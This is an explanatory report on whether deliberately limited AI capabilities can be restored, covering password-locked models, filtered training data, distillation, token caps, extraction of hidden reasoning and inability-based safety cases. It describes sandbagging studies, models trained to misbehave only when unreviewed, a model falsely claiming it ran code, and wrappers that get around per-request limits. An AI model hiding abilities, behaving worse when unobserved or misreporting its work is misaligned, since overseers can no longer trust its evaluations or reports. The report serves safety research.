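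These numbers are for small models from 2023 and 2024 with fairly shallow locks. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. More recent locks can be much stronger. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that two training steps raised a password-locked model's detection of certain software flaws from 0.7% to 61.4%, close to the original model's 71.2%. A model trained to resist such recovery reached only 7.8%.

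### Training only a few parameters

Enough training can teach almost any model something new, even if it had nothing hidden. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried to separate hidden behaviours from newly learned ones by restricting the training. They attach an adapter to the model, update only a random fraction *p* of its parameters on examples of a behaviour, and see how strongly the model then shows that behaviour. They compare this with the result of updating the whole adapter:

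$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training the whole adapter}}$$

If a model already has a behaviour, training a small fraction of its parameters should be enough to bring it out. A test of this used five versions of Qwen3-8B trained to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One version, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Five control models always behaved well. None of ten prompting methods distinguished the two groups, but after training 5% of the parameters, each model with a hidden behaviour showed more of it than its control. Neither group learned anything when too few parameters were trained, and both learned the misbehaviour when too many were.

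The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search over many prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This lets evaluators compare how easily a model learns different behaviours, even if they don't know what triggers the behaviours. The examples need not match the hidden behaviour exactly. Seven models built by another team learned related behaviours more readily than the model they came from. However, Kane and colleagues studied what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and any of these models could write an angry reply. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, and its rates of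 misses and false alarms are unknown.

### Knowledge that was never there

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and an absent one can look the same before any training. Filtering the training data gives researchers a clear example of an absent ability, because the model never sees most of the relevant material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their strictest filter, a list of keywords, removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training phase. They tested for the missing knowledge with public questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated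 subjects.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much training as models could withstand when developers had suppressed the knowledge after the original training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also revived the knowledge in suppressed models but not in filtered ones. The articles probably didn't teach the missing biology, so the suppressed models must have kept much of it.

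O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount of training in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models also lacked only memorized knowledge. They could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one, so a wrapper that looks up documents could supply missing facts without any training.

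Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

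Such a ratio shows how little medicine a model knows. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how hard the missing knowledge is to teach by counting the tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At about one billion parameters, the model needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. They then combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the model's original training tokens.

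The 100,000 tokens is far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering test questions requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this distinction. When they continued training well past the point where text prediction had recovered, the model with active suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much larger and the subject was different, so the two figures don't establish how much training is generally needed to restore filtered knowledge.

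### Distillation that leaves an ability behind

Filtering requires a developer to sort the data before training begins. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get a similar result from a finished model. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. To remove the bilingual model's Korean, they trained it to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

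All three models now behaved almost identically, but when trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the new network learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The same happened in arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. A model can therefore answer like one that lacks an ability while its weights still hold most of what it needs to recover that ability.

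In practice, developers have no model to copy that completely lacks the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues used one whose Korean or multiplication they had suppressed with existing methods. They distilled it into a new student model, which learned the teacher's outward behaviour but not the suppressed skill. Students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were weaker when the suppression had worked badly or had damaged skills the teacher was supposed to keep.

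Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. They mix its weights *θ* with random noise *N*,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

and then train the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. A larger *α* erases more of the old weights, which makes relearning slower but the repair more costly; *β* sets the amount of noise. At its strongest, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model, the method also slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

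Distillation can therefore make it harder to restore an ability. The students in the previous section improved on their teachers by learning from selected answers or training further, but Lee and colleagues' students started with only what the teacher showed them.

### What restoration cost

| Study | Kind of gap | Training used | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Hidden skill in programming or mathematics | One to a few good solutions | Most |
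| Greenblatt and colleagues | Hidden answers to multiple-choice questions | A few hundred examples | Most |
| Kane and colleagues | Hidden habit of claiming to have run code | 5% of an adapter's parameters | 64% of the score from training the whole adapter |
| Lee and colleagues | Korean or arithmetic, left out by distillation | 500 steps | Less than in the suppressed teacher |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents removed | 100,000 tokens | All, for predicting medical text |
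| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents removed, with active suppression | 2.09 million tokens | All, for predicting medical text |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology documents removed | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Limited; models still resisted |

The rows use different models and measures, so small differences between them mean little. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they consistently show that an ability is harder to produce when the weights never contained it.

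### From missing knowledge to a missing compute budget

None of these gaps is a compute limit. A model that never read about a particular virus can't work out the facts by thinking for longer, so someone has to supply them. But if a model's only problem is that it reasons too briefly, it may already know every fact it needs. It could practise on problems with checkable answers and learn from its own successes, as DeepScaleR did when its developers raised its token cap. A learned limit on reasoning may therefore be easier to remove than the resistance of filtered models suggests.

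The password experiments may instead overstate how easily training can restore a missing ability. The locked models had recently been trained on the good answers, so a single example could be enough to switch them from one learned behaviour to the other. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent and depend on context in more complicated ways. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Training under a token cap doesn't reward a model for preserving its longer reasoning behind a trigger, and some of that ability may be lost.

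Zavidnyi and colleagues' capped models would allow a closer test, because the original Qwen model's 78% on the AIME is a known ceiling. Researchers could train a capped version on different numbers of the original model's long solutions and record how much accuracy it regains. If ten solutions restored most of the missing 30 points, the ability to reason at greater length was probably still in the weights.

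## What has been observed in deployed systems

In November 2025 the start-up Poetiq announced results for a wrapper around Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. The wrapper has the model propose a solution, then criticize, revise and check it. Poetiq did not train the model further, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then verified a score of 54% on its semi-private puzzles at $30.57 per puzzle. Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think had held the record, with 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. The cost per solved puzzle was therefore about $57 for Poetiq and $171 for Google.

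This is probably the best-supported public case of an outsider getting more from a model than its developer had. Poetiq had a commercial interest in a high score, but the organization that checked the score had no obvious reason to favour Poetiq over Google. However, the task suits a wrapper, because each puzzle comes with solved examples, and a program can test a proposed rule on them before submitting an answer.

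The evidence for Poetiq's next result is weaker. In December 2025 the company reported 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its "X-High" effort setting, for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score is for the public puzzles, which anyone can study while adjusting a wrapper. Poetiq had also changed its prompt and code.

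Other companies' wrappers have since scored higher. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists 97.9% for Confluence Lab and 95.1% for Imbue, compared with 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. These scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Deep Think's rise from 45% to 84.6% suggests that developers can soon match an earlier wrapper, but outsiders may have built better ones by then.

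### Agent loops in cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot predict every way people will use a model. Among their examples are Poetiq and the systems that outside groups have built to find software vulnerabilities. They write that building a complicated scaffold takes expertise and computation, but anyone can copy it once the method is known. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their proposal to extend governance beyond models to the systems that other companies build on them might suit a model developer. But their argument also implies that a developer's own tests can miss what outsiders will achieve.

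In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude in an agent system to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Freely available software now provides much of the scaffolding for such systems. The cyberattacks in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its more capable Fable or Mythos models.

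Anthropic can see how its customers use Claude, so it is well placed to report that attackers use agent loops. It has an interest in appearing vigilant, but a company gains little from inventing misuse of its own product. The cases are weaker evidence of how much the loops helped, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and nobody tried the same attacks using single answers from the same models.

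### Who controls the effort setting

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can enforce effort levels and token caps, and customers can choose only among the levels offered. For example, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* treats OpenAI's o3-medium and o3-high as separate choices with different costs and accuracy. A provider could also withdraw a level, raise its price or close a customer's account.

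Poetiq got around these controls by making many requests. The customer's budget and any quota on the account then limit the total computation. Poetiq thinks the highest effort level, X-High, was probably cheaper per puzzle than the level below it, because the model reached correct answers sooner.

With an open-weight model, the user runs the program that counts the tokens and can raise or delete the limit. The developer cannot change a copy that someone has already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A user with enough hardware could easily allow that increase. These results come from DeepSeek, which benefits from a favourable comparison. They also describe a model that can use the extra tokens, unlike the capped Qwen models.

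### Reported distillation campaigns

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is about adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. The most detailed public accusation came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

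| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, but a laboratory with more exchanges did not necessarily gain more. The choice of examples can matter more than their number, as it did for Muennighoff and colleagues, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been more useful than a much larger collection of ordinary coding sessions. In some of the exchanges, Claude graded answers, and such grades can guide a student model's reinforcement learning without giving it any text to imitate.

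Anthropic attributed the campaigns with high confidence, based on technical records of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It holds most of those records, so outsiders cannot easily check its conclusion. It also has a stake in that conclusion because it competes with these laboratories and supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. In the same post, it argued that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and is not evidence that the restrictions have failed.

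Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, according to CyberScoop.

OpenAI's first detailed report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, followed on 30 September. It described an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the internal working that the company withholds from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. The requests were attempts, so their number doesn't measure how much reasoning anyone obtained.

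OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and declined to give more detail, citing security. This makes the attribution harder to assess than the existence of the campaign, which OpenAI could observe directly.

### Replies from the accused

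The three laboratories that Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot also did not answer a later request from CyberScoop. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company might have legal reasons not to discuss even a false accusation.

US security agencies accused six companies of distillation on an industrial scale. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September 2026 that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. The ministry has an obvious interest in defending Chinese companies, but its description of the technique is accurate. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but objects to fraudulent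 accounts and unauthorized copying.

During a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his American company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly" (quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*). Musk had little to gain from this admission, so it is better evidence that competitors distil each other's models than an accusation from a rival would be, but it doesn't show how much xAI benefited.

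### The companies' defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimated that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, which Anthropic called "early evidence". A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the estimate refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The estimate covers only extraction that Anthropic can recognize, so the true reduction would be smaller if some distillers had found ways to avoid detection.

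The journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, to defend against distillation, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and some customers had to change their software. The company says it mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also acknowledged that distillers may move to less protected models, in which case a reduction in distillation at one company would overstate the reduction across the industry.

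OpenAI published its own test results in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. The test used other AI models as attackers, giving them only the information available to an outside user. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), these were the average success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
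|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and its defences changed together, so the test doesn't separate their effects. If each successful attack yields one usable piece of reasoning, a distiller who wants 1,000 pieces needs about 1,850 attacks at a 54% success rate and 500,000 at 0.2%. Extraction is still possible at the lower rate, so closing accounts matters because it limits the number of attempts. OpenAI closes between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI's test results come from known kinds of attack, and a new kind might succeed more often.

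Hiding a model's reasoning also affects honest users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that people pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong. The post is a personal opinion and offers no measurements, but it describes a drawback that extraction success rates don't capture.

### What hidden reasoning adds to a student

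Both companies trained student models to test whether protecting the full reasoning is worthwhile. 许 reports that in Anthropic's test, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

OpenAI's test says more about compute limits, because it varied how many tokens the student could use. The teacher was a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two copies of the same student model trained on its outputs, one with summaries of the reasoning and the other with the full text. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning. The next table gives their scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, as 日本時事新聞 reports them:

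| Benchmark | Stage | Token budget | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

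Training on the full reasoning helped at the largest budget but hurt at the small one. On ExploitBench, moving from the small budget to the largest added 22.4 points for the student trained on full reasoning and 8.2 points for the other student. This resembles the reversal that Zavidnyi and colleagues found when they compared capped models with the originals. Long examples may have taught OpenAI's student a style of reasoning that helps only when the budget is large enough to finish it.

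If that is right, distillation can transfer both knowledge of a subject and the ability to use a large compute budget. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one starting model and OpenAI benefits from the conclusion that its hidden reasoning is valuable. The comparison also measures only what full reasoning adds to summaries, not how much the student gained from copying overall. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, and more of it might have narrowed it further.

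### How much distillation explains

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argues in *The distillation panic* that modern training has too many stages to isolate the teacher model's contribution easily. For instance, a developer might use a GPT model to produce examples, train a small model on them to convert PDF files into clean text, use that model to process a huge collection of documents, and train a new model from scratch on the result. GPT would have contributed to the final model, even though that model may never have been trained on any text GPT wrote.

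The teacher can also be an open model. Lambert notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert treats this as a reason to doubt that open-weight developers merely repackage Claude or GPT, since they can get good training data elsewhere. Lambert also has an interest, because Ai2 trained Olmo partly on other models' outputs and broad restrictions on distillation could hurt such work. But Lambert wants companies to be able to stop abuse of their services, and objects mainly to calling that abuse "distillation".

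*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and calls the effect of distilling frontier models "oversold". It accepts that their outputs give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but argues that they are not the main reason for Chinese laboratories' progress and that losing them would not do much harm. This fits Javaheri and colleagues' small experiments, where reinforcement learning alone brought several students close to the level they reached with a teacher. The paper's view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the laboratories' progress depends significantly on American models. Neither side has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the copied data, which would settle the matter.

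### Comparisons nobody has published

The developers of the copied models had not deliberately limited their computation. The accused laboratories sought out strong models that reason at length, and tried to get around a restriction on what users could read. Removing that restriction gives a distiller better training material but doesn't make the teacher reason for longer. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence on whether a student can surpass a teacher that stops reasoning too early.

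Failures are also missing from the public record. A laboratory that copied a million answers and gained nothing would have little reason to disclose the copying or the failure. Wrappers that don't beat the developer's own score rarely make the news, which can make the successful ones look better than they are. Suppose forty companies each build a wrapper that has no effect and test it on 100 puzzles, each of which the model solves half the time. The best of the forty would typically score about 61% by chance. ARC Prize checked Poetiq's score separately, which reduces this problem, but scores that a company chooses and reports itself have no such check.

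Nvidia publishes the data it uses in the later stages of training Nemotron, so outsiders wouldn't need help from any of the companies in the dispute to measure how much a student model gains from distillation. They could retrain Nemotron without the examples that came from other models, apply the same amount of reinforcement learning, and compare the two versions at several token budgets.

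## Safety arguments that rest on designed inability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered "stunting" as a way to control an AI system more intelligent than people. Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives slow hardware, less memory and restricted data as examples. Bostrom argued that a heavily stunted system is just another piece of unintelligent software, while a lightly stunted one may overcome its handicap. Restricting data is also unreliable, because a capable system might infer a great deal from a few facts.

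In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed capping a system's operations per second at the most a human brain performs. They also considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because that is roughly enough for the text of Wikipedia. The storage figure shows how hard it is to choose a limit. A model with four billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the original Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 78% of AIME problems with 64,000 tokens, would fit within it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also warned that limiting hardware is not enough if the system can buy computing power online.

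*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, compares limits on what an AI can do with slowing down AI research. Such limits give people time to find a better solution, but someone less careful may build a system without them in the meantime.

### From stunting to safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a particular use of a system carries an acceptable risk. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long relied on safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI and illustrated the main kinds of argument with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a reliable head of security says it is safe (deference).

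By one definition, an inability argument must hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. A provider's token ceiling or effort setting can't meet that standard, because it disappears when someone else runs the weights. Network depth and learned reasoning length are better candidates because they come with the weights. A token ceiling or effort setting can still support a control argument, which also requires evidence that the restrictions hold.

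Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the easiest ways in which the system could cause serious harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. Choose safe proxy tasks that require similar skills, such as practice puzzles in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of text.
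3. Measure whether the system lets the non-expert perform like a more skilled attacker.
4. Show that the testers brought out as much of the system's ability as that attacker could.

The easiest attacks come first because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but cautions that it might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

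### The argument written out

For a system with a built-in compute limit, the argument runs:

1. The developer built the system for a budget *B* of computation per answer.
2. With budget *B*, the system cannot do the harmful thing *X*.
3. Nobody who can reach the system can lift *B* far enough for it to do *X*.
4. Therefore, the system will not do *X*.

Let *A* be the set of actors who can reach the system, and *E<sub>a</sub>* the set of ways in which actor *a* could run or modify it with the resources available to them. The conclusion requires

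$$\max_{a \in A}\; \max_{e \in E_a} P(X \mid e) < \varepsilon$$

where *P*(*X* | *e*) is the chance that the system does *X* when someone uses it in way *e*, and *ε* is the acceptable risk. A test at budget *B* measures this chance for only one way of using the system. The maximum could be much higher, so most of the argument depends on what the developer knows about other people and their methods.

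The conclusion also covers only the system itself. If someone trains a student model on the system's answers and the student does *X*, the harm happens even if the argument is correct. A developer who wants to prevent the harm therefore has to count distillation among the things an actor can do.

### Which system the argument covers

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing it and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the safety case's unusually explicit structure but found the scope of its argument unclear in several ways.

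The safety case does not specify whether the "AI model" is the language model alone or also includes scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. For a compute limit, this choice determines how much compute is allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a cap on thinking tokens per query, but Huang and Yang's program got around it by making many calls. A safety argument about the model alone would not cover their program.

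The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A larger group is more likely to include someone who builds an effective wrapper. Barrett and colleagues also wanted to know how long the case would remain valid and what would invalidate it, since AI developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the case assumes are missing.

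The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it as a research exercise, in which case some of these gaps would matter less. They had little contact with the company, so it may have unpublished answers. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to this developer in particular.

### When a failed test shows inability

Testing whether a system can do *X* at budget *B* is fairly straightforward if *B* is really the system's limit. Often it is only the limit of the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined this problem at the UK AI Security Institute. They used data from 12 models and seven benchmarks, with three simple methods:

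- They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, this was 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget.
- When the text became too long for the context window, the model summarized its earlier work and continued.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers, sometimes learning after each whether it was correct.

Larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and several other areas. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what the latest models can do. McFadyen and colleagues did not tailor their methods to each benchmark and regard the results as a lower bound. However, telling a model whether its answer is right gives it help that a real user may not be able to give.

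One of the models, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A developer can hardly claim that such a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues had already given inability arguments their lowest rating for scalability, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also predicts that inability arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. These arguments are therefore more useful for small or deliberately limited models.

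Even for those models, "cannot" is a strong claim to base on failed attempts. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times, which is reasonable for an average over many tasks. For a single task, five failures rule out only success rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with *k* attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. If attempts are independent and the attacker can recognize a success, the number of failures *n* that the tester needs is given by

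$$\frac{n}{k} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58$$

To rule out success by an attacker with 1,000 attempts in this way, the tester would have to see about 58,000 failures in a row. Few testers could run that many trials, so they usually need another reason to believe that the success rate is close to zero, such as the system's failure on much easier versions of the task.

### What elicitation has to achieve

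The claim that nobody can lift the limit is the hardest to establish. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can prove that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw, in a cybersecurity benchmark's original tests. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them when it had several.

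They accept a narrower use of evaluations. To assess misuse, testers only need to find what human attackers could get the system to do, not everything it could ever do. That result can bound the risk if the testers have at least as much skill and labour as the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time specialists could probably match a lone criminal, but no team can match everything the world's AI researchers will discover over the next five years. The system and its surroundings must therefore stay the same while people rely on the result, or the testers must repeat their work as methods improve.

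If the testers use fine-tuning, three more conditions apply:

- The training tasks must bring out the same weakness that the final test would.
- The examples or rewards must favour performance at least as good as the system could achieve in real use.
- The training must succeed in removing the weakness, which may require many examples or, in reinforcement learning, enough early successes to reward.

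Testers may strengthen a compute limit they are trying to remove if they train the model on short solutions, or by reinforcement learning under a low token cap. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, for example on human demonstrations, the gold standard for inability arguments. But polished human solutions may be poor examples for removing a learned limit on reasoning, because they leave out most of the false starts and checks that long reasoning contains. A failure to restore the ability would then be weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the training method may have caused the failure.

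### Gains that do not come from the model

In their June 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gains" for improvements that don't depend on a better base model. They describe three main sources:

| Kind of gain | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation when the model runs | Longer reasoning, or many attempts |
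| Systems gain | Additions to a finished model | A scaffold, tools, or fine-tuning for a narrow use |
| Asset gain | Restricted resources that the developer and its testers lack | A government's data on undisclosed software flaws |

An inference gain raises *B* directly, and a systems gain can raise it by organizing many calls. An asset gain can make *X* possible without changing *B* if the system lacked a fact rather than computing time. Developers have little evidence on asset gains because people who hold such assets rarely share them.

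Goemans and colleagues expect that finding the upper limit of a model's capabilities will become harder. They describe a move toward asking instead "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" A developer might ask what two programmers with $10,000 and ordinary customer access could achieve in three months, and separately what a state with the weights could achieve in two years. Testers have a definite task for each question, and the answers may support different decisions. The developer still has to guess which actors matter and what methods they will find.

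Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model remains the main constraint. Many of the best-known successes with scaffolds used models at or near the frontier. For example, Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. They reply that even if frontier models determine the highest capability available, non-model gains make more accessible models more capable, so more people can reach a dangerous level. They want to supplement the governance of models, not replace it.

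Even if this reply is right, the base model may determine the hardest thing anyone can do. An inability argument may well hold if *X* is far beyond the best existing models in the best wrappers. The objection is less reassuring for a capable model with a compute limit, because the base model may already have most of the knowledge and skill that *X* requires.

### One limited model at four levels of access

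Suppose a company trains a model to reason for about 4,000 tokens and serves it with a hard cap of 8,000 tokens per request. *X* is writing a working attack on a certain program. A comparable model without the limit succeeds half the time, using 30,000 tokens. The limited model succeeds once in 2,000 requests, and each request costs 10 cents.

An attacker who can test each answer on a private copy of the program has a 95% chance of success after 6,000 requests, which cost $600. Before then, the company might notice thousands of similar requests and close the account. If the model's success rate is zero, more attempts won't help, and the attacker needs a wrapper that divides the problem or carries useful notes from one request to the next. Researchers have not tested whether such wrappers restore the abilities of a model with a learned cap.

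A customer of a fine-tuning service could upload long worked solutions to train the model to reason for longer, or perhaps use reinforcement learning with a higher token cap. Muennighoff and colleagues taught a model to reason for longer with only 1,000 examples and about seven processor-hours, though their model had never learned to stop early. The company's 8,000-token cap would still apply to every request, so the customer would also need a wrapper to complete 30,000 tokens of reasoning across several requests. The company can inspect the training data, refuse the job and test the new model before serving it. But the original safety case describes the model before fine-tuning, so the company would need to make the argument again for each customer's version.

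Someone with the weights can ignore the company's cap and train the model for as long as they can afford. Luo and colleagues spent about $4,500 on all of DeepScaleR's training, including the stages that raised its token cap. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one would cost more. The company can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so its safety argument must cover everyone with enough money and skill, now and in the future.

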